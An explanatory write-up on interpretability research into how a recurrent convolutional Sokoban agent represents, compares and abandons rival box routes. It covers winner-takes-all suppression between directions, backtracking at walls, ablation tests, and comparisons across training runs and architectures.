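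Their informal notes on the individual channels are more specific. They describe L1H25, one of the combined channels, as showing "all-possible-paths-leading-to-targets" and suggest that it is probably involved in search during the first steps. L1H9, another combined channel, seems to include alternative paths too. When they disabled it, the agent's solutions became slightly longer on some levels, so its contents may help the agent find short routes. They also suggest, with a question mark, that the player-down channel L1H18 stores alternative moves.

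These notes fit the parallel-candidates account better than any of the earlier probe results for a single box, but they are descriptions by eye, with no measurements of how often an alternative appears or how long it lasts. Combined channels are also hard to interpret because they mix directions. If one is active on two branches, the branches could be rival routes for one box or compatible routes for two boxes. The separate box-right and box-down channels distinguish these cases better, especially on a board with only one box.

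## Two equally good routes for one box

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down, as on the four-by-four board described earlier. They plotted one box-down channel (L1H17) and one box-right channel (L1H13) at each tick. At first both routes were active, with "down" and "right" about equally strong on the box's square. Four ticks later, "down" dominated there. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

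This experiment is the clearest evidence that the network can hold two rival routes for one box at the same time. *Interpreting learned search*, the earlier version of the paper published at ICLR 2026, already contains the experiment, along with the removal of the connections and a further test in which one route is longer.

### From two routes to one

The researchers number steps and ticks from zero, so "step 0, tick 1" is the second tick of the game. On that numbering, the contest goes like this:

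| Moment | Ticks completed | What the channels show |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0, tick 1 | 2 | both routes visible, similar activation for "down" and "right" on the box's square |
| Step 1, tick 2 | 6 | "down" has won on the box's square |
| Step 2, tick 1 | 8 | end of the period in which the routes are extended |

Both routes appear so early because the encoder's filters place the first segments at the box and the target. The plan extension kernels then lengthen both routes, just as they lengthen the routes that the agent carries out. This suggests that both are candidate plans, although the first segments alone could be just a reaction to the picture. The losing route persists if nothing suppresses it.

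The overlap is also hard to explain as anything other than rivalry. L1H13 and L1H17 are both in the middle layer, so the overlap doesn't come from one layer showing an old plan while another shows a new one. Both are short-term channels, and the box leaves its starting square only once on either route, so "right" on that square can't be a push planned for after the push down.

"Down" wins on the box's square two ticks before the extension ends. So the network apparently chooses while the routes are still growing, rather than finishing both and then comparing them.

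It also happens after the agent's first move, which comes at the end of step 0. On the four-by-four board, that move takes the player either to the square above the box, ready to push it down, or to the square on its left, ready to push it right. If the agent then settles on the other direction, the player has to come back, which wastes two moves. Something similar may explain why, in one level of the steering experiments, the player walked three steps towards one of two equally long paths before turning round, although those were paths for the player rather than the box.

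After the first move, the network receives a new picture with the player on a different square, which could favor one of two nearly equal routes. This can't fully explain why the other route disappears, because the network without the connections also receives new pictures and keeps both routes.

### How one direction suppresses another

Taufeeque and colleagues call the process a winner-takes-all mechanism. On each square, every short-term direction strengthens itself and subtracts from the other directions, but this does not apply to long-term channels.

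The result of these additions and subtractions passes through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

The sigmoid turns an input of 3 into 0.95 and an input of −3 into 0.05. It controls a gate for each direction, so when one direction gets clearly ahead, its gate is almost fully open and the gates for the other directions are almost shut. The researchers compare the combined effect to an argmax, which picks out the largest of several numbers.

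An example with invented strengths shows how a contest can go. Suppose that a direction has an effect of 0.5 on itself and −0.2 on another direction. With $d$ for "down" and $r$ for "right" on the box's square, a much simplified update is

$$d' = 0.5\,d - 0.2\,r, \qquad r' = 0.5\,r - 0.2\,d.$$

Let "down" start at 0.50 and "right" at 0.45, values that are also invented. The first update gives $0.25 - 0.09 = 0.160$ for "down" and $0.225 - 0.10 = 0.125$ for "right". Repeating it gives:

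| Update | Down | Right | Right as a share of down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.450 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.125 | 78% |
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 55% |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.004 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.010 | −0.002 | below zero |

Both numbers shrink in this example, although the winning route's number does not shrink in the real network. The example leaves out the gates, the encoder's input at every tick, and the support each square gets from its neighbours. Only the relative gap between the two directions is meaningful. It is a coincidence that "right" falls below zero at the fourth update and the real contest takes four ticks, since different strengths or starting values would give a different number, and each tick runs all three layers.

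The example does show why a small lead is enough. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

$$d' + r' = 0.3\,(d + r), \qquad d' - r' = 0.7\,(d - r).$$

The difference shrinks more slowly than the sum, so relative to the sum it grows by a factor of $7/3$ at every update. If "right" starts at 0.25 instead of 0.45, it falls below zero at the second update. If it starts at 0.499, almost level with "down", this takes nine updates. With these strengths, even nearly equal routes don't overlap for long. If the real network behaves similarly, most overlaps between rival routes will be brief, and those that last long enough to see easily will be between nearly equal routes, like the two on this level.

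An exact tie would never end under these equations, because a difference of zero stays zero. The four-by-four board comes close to producing one. It is symmetric about the diagonal from the player through the box to the target, so the layout favours neither route. A network that treated all directions alike could not break the tie.

In the trained network, "down" on average strengthens itself slightly more than "right" does, and Taufeeque and colleagues identify this as the tie-breaker. Suppose the two self-strengths of 0.5 become 0.52 for "down" and 0.48 for "right", again invented numbers, and both directions start at 0.50. After one update "down" is at 0.160 and "right" at 0.140, and "right" falls below zero at the fourth update. The bias can also reverse a small lead. If "right" starts at 0.50 and "down" at 0.49, "down" leads by 0.155 to 0.142 after one update.

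This also suggests why brief steering can have a lasting effect when two routes are equally good. Adding a little activation for one direction while the two are almost equally active gives that direction a lead, which the mechanism then amplifies. After a few ticks the other route is no longer active, so the steering doesn't need to continue.

### Removing the connections

Taufeeque and colleagues used ablation, which means removing part of a network to see what changes, to test whether the two directions suppress each other. They set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero and ran the level again. This time, the route that goes right and then down did not disappear. In their conference slides, they describe the network as unable to select a plan after this change.

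In the simplified equations, the ablation removes the terms with −0.2. Each direction is then multiplied by 0.5 at every update, regardless of the other's value, so "right" stays at 90% of "down".

The parallel-candidates account predicts this result. The ablation makes it unlikely that the losing route was going to fade anyway, for example because the encoder's first segments are short-lived.

The test is imperfect because it seems to have removed more than the suppression. Each kernel has nine weights. The central weight connects the two directions on the same square and produces the suppression. The other eight connect neighbouring squares, and some of them carry a route round a corner. The researchers describe removing whole kernels, which would include the turning connections between "down" and "right".

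Both routes could still form without the turning connections, because each has only one corner, where a straight trail from the box can meet a straight trail from the target. Removing these connections should also weaken routes, if it does anything, so it wouldn't explain why the losing route survives. The missing suppression is still the best explanation, but removing only the central weights would confirm it or rule it out.

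Suppression on the box's square directly explains the loss of only one arrow. On the four-by-four board, the losing route has three more, on squares that the winning route doesn't use, and "down" can't suppress "right" where there is no "down". These arrows probably fade because the extension kernels no longer pass them positive activation from the box's square, and may pass them negative activation instead. The mechanism therefore selects a direction on one square rather than comparing whole routes, and the rest of the losing route is then cut off from the box.

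For the same reason, it can't separate two routes that run in the same direction on different squares, such as two downward trails in neighbouring columns. Taufeeque and colleagues found another set of weights that helps with this. When the network copies a box-down signal to the player-down channel one square higher, box-down signals in the columns on either side weaken the copy. So two neighbouring trails weaken each other when the network turns the box's route into a path for the player.

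Another selection happens just before the agent moves. The player-movement channels for each direction subtract from the next-move channels for all the other directions. The network can therefore produce a definite move while two routes for a box are still active, so a definite move doesn't show that one route has been selected.

None of these mechanisms obviously resolves the conflict when two boxes have routes to the same target. Those routes can enter the target from different sides and share no other square. The weights that resolve such conflicts have not been identified.

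### A longer route that wins

The two routes in the first level are equally long, so they can't show whether the network tends to select shorter ones. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues used a level in which the left-hand route from the box to the target has 13 squares and the right-hand one has seven. They wrote most of both routes into the network's starting state, leaving a gap before the target in each, then let the network continue.

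| Missing from the 13-square route | Missing from the 7-square route | Route that wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 squares | 2 squares | 13 squares |
| 3 squares | 2 squares | 7 squares |

When the gaps were equal, both routes reached the target, but the longer one arrived with stronger activation and suppressed the shorter one. Widening the gap in the longer route by one square reversed the result.

The researchers conclude that the network favours the route closest to completion, whatever its total length. They attribute the longer route's greater strength in the first case to the kernels that extend routes straight ahead, which have larger weights than the turning kernels. A route with a straight final stretch should therefore arrive with stronger activation than one that turns near the target.

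The choice in the first case is poor in terms of reward. The longer route needs six more pushes, and each move reduces the reward by 0.1, so it earns 0.6 less before counting any difference in how far the player walks.

In ordinary play the two standards usually agree, because a route normally has to grow from nothing. Suppose a trail from the box and a trail from the target each grow by one square per update. Together they complete a seven-square route in four updates and a 13-square route in seven. The shorter route is complete first, and the winner-takes-all mechanism then makes it stable and removes any others for the same box. The network can therefore end up with short routes without measuring their length.

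This also indicates when the agent could wrongly choose a longer route. The longer route could have a head start, for example because part of it was left over from an earlier plan, or the shorter one could have more corners, since turns receive weaker support. Bush and colleagues saw something like the first case in a different agent, which sometimes kept its longer route after they removed a wall. Nobody has looked for the cause in that agent's weights.

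The experiment used only one level and two starting states, both artificial. The network might never produce two routes in quite this condition by itself. But in the first state, the routes differ in length while being equally close to completion, which rarely happens otherwise, and one square was enough to change the outcome.

Other influences are less well understood. Taufeeque and colleagues report that moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can sometimes change which route the network chooses, regardless of which is better. They also suspect that some of the channels they couldn't label contain rules of thumb that matter more on difficult levels. They are confident that such channels affect the agent's moves only through the short-term path channels. If so, an unlabelled channel could determine the choice by slightly increasing one route's activation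 or reducing another's, after which the winner-takes-all mechanism would select the stronger route.

### Activation as a kind of value

In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. Many search programs use one to choose between plans. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activations in the path channels play a similar part in this network. (This is separate from the network's official estimate of future reward, which it produces alongside each move.)

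The strength of the activations determines which of two routes survives. The extension kernels pass activation along a route in both directions, so what happens at one end can affect the strength at the other. A dead end far from the box can eventually weaken the activation for the first push towards it, much as a search program passes a bad outcome back to the move that led there.

The researchers qualify the comparison. A conventional program stores the value of a plan as a number, but this network has no single number for a route, because the activations on the route's squares differ and keep influencing one another until they settle. More importantly, the researchers say that the activations don't capture a route's length at all, although every move lowers the reward. One heading in the slides by Taufeeque and colleagues is "Value function (plan selection)", but the conclusion uses the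 more cautious "sort of a value function". The ICLR version keeps the comparison, but its title now refers to path channels and plan extension kernels and no longer includes "value function".

The claim that the network picks the route with the highest value is informative only if there is an independent measure of how good a route is, and stronger activation goes with better routes by that measure. If "value" just means whatever decides between two routes, then the activations are values by definition, and the claim means only that the strongest activation wins.

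Reward is the natural measure of a route, and activation tracks it only partly. Activation does reflect whether a route reaches the target, which matters most for reward, since even six wasted pushes lose less reward than failing to place one box. Taufeeque and colleagues call the differences from the true reward benign, partly because the network still tends to get its boxes to targets by short routes.

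In the one experiment with routes of different lengths, the network chose the longer route when both were equally close to completion. In the level with equally good routes, its choice depends on a built-in bias towards "down" that is unrelated to reward. The A* search algorithm would choose between two finished routes by their path cost, whereas this network seems to usually choose the route that connects first.

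This also affects whether the network counts as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. Taufeeque and colleagues present it as a concrete example in their slides, where they describe search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. In the two-route level, the network holds two plans for a box and selects one, which matches an important part of that description. However, it holds only two plans rather than many, and "first to connect" is only loosely a criterion. Someone who thinks search requires predicting how well each plan would turn out could accept every measurement here and still deny that the network searches.

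### Why the earlier probes missed it

Taufeeque and colleagues had previously reported finding no simultaneous plans in this agent. They left five steps (15 ticks) out of their probe's training data, and on the two-route level "down" had won on the box's square after six ticks. Even a probe trained on the omitted ticks would have shown only one of the two directions on that square.

The negative finding therefore no longer holds for the agent in general, since on at least one level it has two active routes for one box. The other half of the finding, that no mechanism compares plans by their value, is harder to judge. The winner-takes-all mechanism does compare something, but whether that counts as value again depends on the definition.

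### How often this happens

Taufeeque and colleagues designed the level to have two equally good routes, and they say they often used custom levels to demonstrate a mechanism in isolation. The experiment shows that the network can hold rival routes and prune them. The paper doesn't report how often a box has two active routes on the ordinary levels the agent trained on, so the network could do this for most boxes or for very few.

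A convolution applies the same kernels to every square of every board, so the suppression between "down" and "right" operates throughout ordinary play, not just on the test level. It is still unknown how often two directions are strong enough to compete.

There is some reason to expect close contests to be fairly common. When a box has to go two squares down and two squares right across open floor, there are six orders in which to make the four pushes. The wall in the middle of the four-by-four board rules out four of them, so without it there would be more possible rivals. But the larger weights for straight extension favour routes with few turns, and walls in real levels leave many boxes with only one sensible route. The encoder's filters may also give one direction such a large initial advantage that the other has little effect.

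Researchers could measure this with the channels they have already identified. They could run the agent on a few thousand ordinary levels and record the four short-term directions on each box's square at every tick of the first three steps. They would count a contest when two directions are both well above the background at the same tick and one then fades without the agent ever making that push. The threshold would be a matter of judgement, so they could report the rate at several thresholds. They could then repeat the count with the connections between directions removed, to see how many of the losing routes fade because of a rival and how many would have faded anyway.

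## How a blocked route is abandoned

On the level with two equally good routes, one route disappears because the other suppresses it. Taufeeque and colleagues found that when a route runs into a wall and no other route is strong enough to suppress it, the network drops it through a different process, which they call backtracking. The wall produces negative activation, which spreads back along the route and erases it as far as an earlier fork, where another direction can then take over.

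### A dead end on a 20×20 board

They demonstrate this on a 20×20 level with three marked squares, D1, D2 and D3. The sketch below shows only the part near the target. It is not to scale, and it leaves out the floor where the player walks:

```
     1  2  3  4  5
1    #  →  →  →  ↓
2                ↓
3       ?  ?  ?  ↓
4                T
```

D1 is the fork at row 3, column 5, D2 is the corner at row 1, column 5, and D3 is the wall at row 1, column 1. The trail grows backwards from the target, but the arrows point the way the box would travel. The question marks show the branch that eventually works.

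At D1, the trail can continue straight up or turn left. It goes up because straight extension is stronger than turning. At D2 it meets a wall and turns left, and the network marks the new stretch in a box-right channel, L2H9. Then it reaches the wall at D3 and has nowhere to go. The paper and the conference slides by Taufeeque and colleagues together give these times, again counting steps and ticks from zero:

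| Moment | Ticks completed | What the box channels show |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, tick 0 | 4 | one trail growing from the box and another from the target |
| Step 5, tick 1 | 17 | the target's trail has reached D3, where activation is negative |
| Step 9, tick 1 | 29 | the trail takes the other branch at D1 and joins the box's trail |

The negative activation comes mainly from the output gate. In a standard LSTM this gate ranges from 0 to 1, but in this network it ranges from −1 to 1, and it is strongly negative on wall squares such as D3. A channel's output is $h = o \tanh(c)$. Suppose the extension kernels bring $c$ to 0.6. On free floor, with $o = 0.8$, the output is 0.43 and the route gets longer. On a wall, with $o = -0.8$, the output is −0.43.

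The extension kernels carry negative numbers along a route just as they carry positive ones. A box on this route would travel from D3 to D2, so the forward kernels take the negative activation back towards the fork. A simplified version shows the effect on three squares between a wall and a fork. At each update, a square keeps half its value and adds half the value of its neighbour on the wall's side. The wall stays at −0.8, and all the numbers are invented:

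| Update | Next to the wall | Middle | Next to the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | −0.45 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 3 | −0.63 | −0.10 | 0.43 |
| 4 | −0.71 | −0.36 | 0.16 |
| 5 | −0.76 | −0.54 | −0.10 |

The value at the square next to the fork doesn't change for two updates, and it falls below zero only at the fifth. In the real network, the weakening eventually reaches D1, and the left branch becomes active.

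### Changing the sign at the wall

To test this explanation, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the activations on the wall squares near D3 with their absolute values, so −0.8, for example, became 0.8. With this change, the trail did not retreat. By step 9, the box-right channel showed a route that seemed to run straight through the wall.

The sign of the activation at the wall determines whether the network abandons this route. It is less clear whether the negative activation alone causes the abandonment, because the test replaces it with positive activation instead of only removing it. In the simplified example, a wall at 0.8 raises the neighbouring square from 0.60 to 0.70 at the first update, while a wall at zero lets it fall to 0.30. The route in the example would therefore fade even without a negative signal, because nothing supports its far end. Setting the wall squares to zero in the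 real network would show whether an unsupported route can persist there.

The researchers also ran a wider test on 512 levels. They looked for squares on a planned route whose activation fell by more than half in a single step, just after a neighbouring square had become negative in the same channel. They then made the neighbour positive and counted a success if the activation on the route no longer fell. If a square's activation would normally drop from 0.8 to 0.3 but drops only to 0.6 after the change, that case counts as a failure, even though the change prevented most of the drop.

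| Channels | Success rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 85.1% | ±5.0 points |
| Short-term | 48.9% | ±3.3 points |

If these are ordinary binomial margins, they imply roughly 200 long-term cases and 900 short-term ones. There may be fewer abandoned routes than cases, since several cases may belong to one route, but the counts suggest that backtracking happens well beyond the level built to demonstrate it.

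Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the gap to the different uses of the two kinds of channel. In long-term channels, negative activation mostly means that a route has failed. In short-term channels, it also contributes to the winner-takes-all mechanism and to rules of thumb that keep boxes out of dead ends. They expect the short-term result to improve if these other cases are excluded, which is plausible, but they haven't reported that result.

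The encoder's deletion of completed pushes could also contribute to the gap, because it can look like a sudden loss of activation. This deletion should affect short-term channels more, and changing a neighbouring square would not necessarily prevent it. The researchers don't mention excluding such cases.

The 85.1% figure also needs a comparison, because positive activation on any neighbouring square might support a route through the extension kernels, even if that square did not cause the fall. Repeating the test with a neighbour that was not negative would show how much of the success comes from this extra support.

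### Whether the second branch was already there

On the 20×20 level, the second branch takes over after the first fails, as the replacement account predicts. Bush and colleagues saw a similar sequence when they added walls to another agent's levels, but here the researchers could also stop the change by altering the activation at the obstacle.

The network replaces only part of an unfinished route. The failed trail never reached the box. The box had its own trail, which was visible by step 1 and later joined the new branch. Some of the final route therefore existed before the failure, but it is unclear whether the branch to the left of D1 did too.

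The turning kernel acts at every update, not just after a failure. While the trail passes through D1, the kernel keeps adding some "right" activation on the left branch. Whether this rises above zero depends on how strongly the straight branch suppresses it. As a rough model, let

$$R = tF - wS,$$

where $R$ is the activation at the start of the left branch, $F$ is the trail's activation at the fork and $S$ is the activation of the straight branch beyond it. The turning weight is $t$ and the strength of suppression is $w$. With $t = 0.3$ and $F = 1$, two invented values of $w$ give:

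| Suppression $w$ | $R$ before the failure ($S = 0.9$) | $R$ after the failure ($S = 0.2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.06 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

The left branch appears only after the failure when suppression is stronger, but when suppression is weaker it is present from the start, at about half the strength it reaches later. The same weights would play the same role in both cases, so holding a second option and building one may differ only in degree.

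Taufeeque and colleagues write that the failure allows the other branch "to activate", which suggests that it was inactive before, but they don't give its activation at earlier ticks. They say that a winner-takes-all mechanism makes the trail go straight at D1, but this mechanism excludes long-term channels, including L2H9, in which they show the box-right part of the route. A weak "right" signal could therefore have survived in L2H9 before the failure, even if "down" had won in the short-term channels.

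It is also unclear where the two directions compete. In the sketch, both routes include the push down from D1, but one brings the box to D1 with a push down from the square above, and the other with a push right from the square on the left. These pushes start from different squares, whereas the winner-takes-all mechanism acts between directions on one square. Either the suppression also reaches neighbouring squares, or the description of a contest at D1 is a simplification.

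A direct measurement would record the short-term and long-term box-right channels on the first few squares of the left branch, from the tick when the trail reaches D1 until the switch. The background level could come from squares beside a straight trail where a wall rules out a turn. Activation above that level before the trail reaches D3 would mean the network already held the option in some form. Activation on a single square may be only a by-product of the turning kernel, but a trail of several squares that continued towards the box would be a rival route.

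Researchers could then erase the signal just before the straight branch fails. If the switch came later than usual, the earlier signal had helped to prepare it. Researchers can't tell from the published times whether it did, because 12 ticks pass between the picture of the dead end and the picture of the new route. With three layers per tick, that allows 36 updates, plenty to build a branch from nothing on a 20×20 board.

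### Failure and competition

Backtracking and the winner-takes-all mechanism both remove routes, but they leave different traces:

| | Removal by failure | Removal by competition |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | an obstacle at the end of the route | a stronger direction on the same square |
| Where the loss begins | at the obstacle, moving back towards the fork | on the square where the directions compete |
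| Second active route needed | no | yes |
| Where it acts | most clearly in long-term channels | in short-term channels |
| What prevents it | making the activation at the obstacle positive | removing the connections between directions |

Timing should also help distinguish backtracking from competition. Backtracking can begin only after the trail reaches the obstacle and the negative activation returns, so a dead end farther from the fork should delay the switch. Competition can begin as soon as both directions are active. Moving D3 farther from D1, while keeping the rest of the level as similar as possible, would test this.

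An earlier maze experiment shows a purer form of removal by failure. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes this work, which dates from February 2023 and led to the Sokoban research. A recurrent convolutional network learned to mark the path between two points in 9×9 mazes and was then run on a 33×33 maze. Judging by the pictures of its output, negative values start at the dead ends and spread along the corridors. At a junction, they spread into the last corridor only once all the others are negative, so that eventually only the path is left unfilled.

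These mazes have no loops, so there is only one path between any two points. The network can fill many dead ends at once, so it can remove failed routes without considering them one by one. In the Sokoban level, the evidence that one route replaces another is the order of events at D1, not the negative activation itself.

Filling dead ends is not enough to solve a maze with loops, because both sides of a loop can lead to the goal and the solver has to compare distances. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) describes CRAM, a maze solver that learns to fill dead ends but solves none of a harder set of mazes with loops. CRAM solves 99.9% of these mazes with an extra layer whose values fall by a fixed amount with each step away from the goal.

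In the Sokoban level with two equally good routes, neither route has a dead end, so backtracking can't choose between them. The network therefore also needs competition, which compares the strength of activations rather than distances. On the 20×20 level, competition and backtracking may both operate at the same fork. The network tries the straight branch first because its activations are stronger, and backtracking later removes it.

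### When routes fade or get stuck

The earlier 40×40 level, on which routes fade after 10 to 15 squares, is an enlarged version of this one. The network fails on it and on a 30×30 version, presumably because the 10×10 training boards never required longer trails. The extension kernels also carry the negative activation, so a distant dead end may be unable to reverse the choice at a fork even if the trail reaches it.

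Scaling the same weights by 1.2, as in the zigzag test, lets the network solve both versions. This modest change can have a large effect because it compounds with each extension. Suppose that each extension passes on 80% of the activation. After 15 squares, the original network has $0.8^{15}$, or about 4%, of the activation left. Scaling the 0.8 by 1.2 gives 0.96, and $0.96^{15}$ is about 54%. The route still fades eventually, as Taufeeque and colleagues found on much larger levels.

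Scaling by 1.4 instead would turn 0.8 into 1.12, so the activation would grow with each square until the gates limited it. Routes could then stay active without support from a box or a target. This may explain what happened on the 40×40 level with a factor of 1.4. The plan got stuck in a loop and could not backtrack to explore other paths, while activations elsewhere changed chaotically at every step. Each square in a loop would support the next, and the negative activation from a wall might be too weak to break the loop.

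Backtracking therefore seems to need weights strong enough to carry information between a fork and a distant wall but weak enough for the network to abandon a failed route. Scaling all the network's weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well.

### Choices that remain unexplained

Even in levels of ordinary size, backtracking and competition don't fully predict which route the network will choose. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain the route switches caused by tiny changes to a level. They also don't explain when the agent switches between boxes. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which shortens the player's walk.

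These unexplained switches complicate experiments that compare two versions of a level. If moving a wall changes the route, the cause might be a dead end in a new place or a small change in the encoder's output that changes a choice somewhere else. An experiment on the distance between D1 and D3 would therefore need many layouts, and controls in which researchers change a wall irrelevant to both branches.

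## Whether other training runs and architectures agree

The experiments on the two-route level, on removing the connections between directions and on backtracking all used the same trained network. Training starts from random weights, so another run on the same levels could produce a different algorithm. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore examined four more DRC(3,3) networks, each from a separate training run. They found path channels, plan extension kernels and signs of competition between directions in these networks too. But they compared only channels and weights, and don't report running any of the four on the two-route level.

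### Four more training runs

The researchers sorted the first network's 96 channels by hand. For the other networks, they wrote a program that tests how well each channel predicts the later moves of boxes or the player in each direction, allowing for small offsets and for channels that use negative numbers. The program labels a channel if the AUC is above 95%. A channel counts as long-term if it predicts moves 50 steps ahead better than it predicts the next move, and as short-term if the reverse is true.

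| Network | Box channels | Player channels | Long-term | Short-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 7 | 5 | 33 |
| Second | 21 | 7 | 2 | 26 |
| Third | 28 | 8 | 5 | 31 |
| Fourth | 27 | 8 | 5 | 30 |
| Fifth | 27 | 6 | 5 | 28 |
| Average | 26.8 | 7.2 | 4.4 | 29.6 |

These counts are rough, because the program's box and player labels for the original network match the hand labels with an F1 of only 73.7%. The program finds 31 box channels where the researchers found 20, and five long-term channels in total where they found seven for boxes alone. The similarity between the runs is therefore more informative than the exact counts. The second network stands out because it has only two long-term channels, too few for one per direction. It may store later pushes differently, or the program may have missed some channels.

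The method also tends to leave out the channels most likely to show rejected routes, because a channel that often marks routes the agent doesn't take predicts the agent's moves less well and may fall below the threshold. The table therefore can't show whether the other networks have anything like L1H25, the channel in the original network that seems to mark all possible routes to the targets.

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the winner-takes-all mechanism by averaging the weights between box channels for each pair of directions. In their appendix, they write that "most" of the networks show the full pattern of self-strengthening and mutual suppression, and they describe the connections between different directions as "negative or weaker". But in the caption to the accompanying figure, they write that all of the networks show the pattern. They do not identify an exception in either place.

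The difference between "negative" and "weaker" matters. In the simplified equations used earlier for the two-route level, each direction had an effect of 0.5 on itself and −0.2 on the other. Suppose that the second number is 0.1 instead, which is weaker but still positive. If "down" starts at 0.50 and "right" at 0.45, one update gives

$$d' = 0.5 \times 0.50 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.295, \qquad r' = 0.5 \times 0.45 + 0.1 \times 0.50 = 0.275.$$

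"Right" has risen from 90% of "down" to 93%, so the routes have become more equal and neither wins. A network with connections like these would need some other way to choose. However, a positive average could also come from the program's labelling mistakes, since the average includes both competing and non-competing channels.

Running the two-route level on the other four networks would be a more direct test. It could also show whether the original network's slight preference for "down" is an accident of its training. Nothing in the game favours "down" over "right", so other networks might well prefer "right".

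### When competition appears in training

Taufeeque and colleagues also looked at saved versions of the original network to find out when its directions began to compete. They averaged the weights from each short-term box direction to itself ("self") and to the other directions ("cross"), and combined the two averages:

$$\frac{\text{self} - \text{cross}}{|\text{self}| + |\text{cross}|}.$$

This measure is +1 when directions strengthen themselves and suppress one another, and −1 when the signs are reversed. For the first 10 million steps of training, both averages are close to zero and the measure is about −1. It then rises quickly and reaches +1 by about 19 million steps, less than 1% of the 2 billion training steps.

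The jump looks more dramatic than the change in the weights. Whenever "self" is positive and "cross" is negative, the measure is exactly +1, however small they are:

| Self | Cross | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.01 | −1 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | +1 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | +1 |

The first two rows are invented, but the last is close to the finished network, where "self" is about 0.5 and "cross" is about −0.2. The measure therefore shows when the sign changed, but not when competition became strong enough to remove a route, and the weights kept growing after 19 million steps.

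The agent also gained much of its skill after the first 100 million training steps. In the earlier behavioural study by Taufeeque and colleagues, DRC(3,3) solved 47.9% of medium levels at that point and 76.6% by the end of training. Most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps. It grew slightly until about 200 million, then levelled off on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. The researchers speculate that the network learned to judge better when to take extra time on medium levels without being made to.

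Bush and colleagues found a similar early development in their agent. They saved a version every million transitions for the first 50 million and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels each could solve with five thinking steps but not without them. Versions with more readable plans gained more from the extra steps, as did versions whose decoded plans improved more during those steps.

Competition appears in one agent during the same early period in which the other develops readable plans and starts to benefit from thinking steps. This timing doesn't show that competition causes either change. The agents had different rewards and training settings, so 19 million steps may not be the same stage of training for both. Many abilities also improve together early in training, which could produce these correlations without a direct link.

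Testing saved versions of one agent on the two-route level would help show whether the competition weights remove the losing route. If they do, a version from before the change of sign should keep both routes, as the finished network did after the researchers removed the connections. The test would work only if such an early version already formed routes, and nobody has reported whether it does.

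### DRC networks of other shapes

Both groups studied other networks as well, but mostly to find out whether they had plans:

| Network | Studied by | Training steps | Evidence about rival routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1) | Taufeeque and colleagues | 2 billion | none reported |
| DRC(1,9) | Bush and colleagues | 100 million | none reported |
| DRC(9,1) | Bush and colleagues | 100 million | none reported |
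| ResNet, 24 blocks | Bush and colleagues | 250 million | two boxes sent to one target |
| ResNet, 9 blocks | Taufeeque and colleagues | 2 billion | none reported |

DRC(1,1) has one recurrent layer and runs it once per move. Its box-direction probe reached an F1 of 72.3% on medium levels. The probe predicted near-term pushes well but was worse than the DRC(3,3) probe at predicting distant ones. The network solved 28.1% of medium levels without thinking steps and 33.9% with six, and its plans became longer and more accurate during those steps. It also walks in circles early in a level, and thinking steps remove more than 60% of these circles.

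Unlike in DRC(3,3), the levels that DRC(1,1) solves only with more thinking steps don't have longer solutions on average. Taufeeque and colleagues take this as a sign that the smaller network has limited capacity for planning. Its routes may stop growing beyond a certain length, however much time it has. So the link between thinking time and solution length, which gave shaky support to the single-route account in DRC(3,3), doesn't extend to every DRC network.

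DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1) both make nine successive updates per move, as DRC(3,3) does, but DRC(9,1) has nine sets of weights and DRC(1,9) has one. DRC(9,1) solved 94.2% of unseen levels, and DRC(1,9) solved 84.9%. With five thinking steps, DRC(9,1) solved an additional 5.3% of medium levels, while DRC(1,9) solved only an additional 0.8%. If Bush and colleagues used 1,000 levels again, DRC(1,9) solved just eight more levels, which is weak evidence that it benefits from extra time.

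Steering and probing nevertheless suggest that both networks use plans. In DRC(9,1), a probe can clearly decode box directions only in layers 6 to 8. Probing is somewhat more accurate in layer 8, but steering a box works much better in layer 6. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may change its box routes in layer 6 and merely represent them in the layers above.

If one layer changes a box's route and later layers copy the change, the layers could briefly show different routes even if the network evaluates only one at a time. Disagreement between layers was the best hint of two routes for one box in Bush and colleagues' main agent, but it could be due to this delay.

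A contest could also be easier or harder to see in these networks. On the two-route level, "down" took four ticks to beat "right" in DRC(3,3), and each layer updates once per tick. If a contest needed the same number of updates in the other networks, it would last four moves in DRC(1,1) but less than half a move in DRC(1,9). One picture per move would then show it in DRC(1,1) but probably not in DRC(1,9). Bush and colleagues' pictures of DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1) show only the end of each move.

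### Networks without memory

A ResNet is a convolutional network that passes each picture of the board through a stack of blocks, each adding to the previous block's result. It has no memory between moves, so it can't keep a second route in reserve, and any comparison of routes has to happen within one pass through the blocks.

Bush and colleagues trained a 24-block ResNet and used probes to read its plan after each block. The probe for box directions improved until about block 10, and the probe for the player's path until about block 16. This suggests that the network works out the box routes before the player's path. They also drew the box plan after each of the first ten blocks at the start of four levels. By the tenth block, the network had a working plan in two of the four levels.

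In one of these two levels, both boxes on the left have rival routes to the leftmost target after the first block. The upper box can't reach any other target, and the network later routes the lower box to a target farther away. The description is very similar to that of one of the DRC examples, and the level may be the same.

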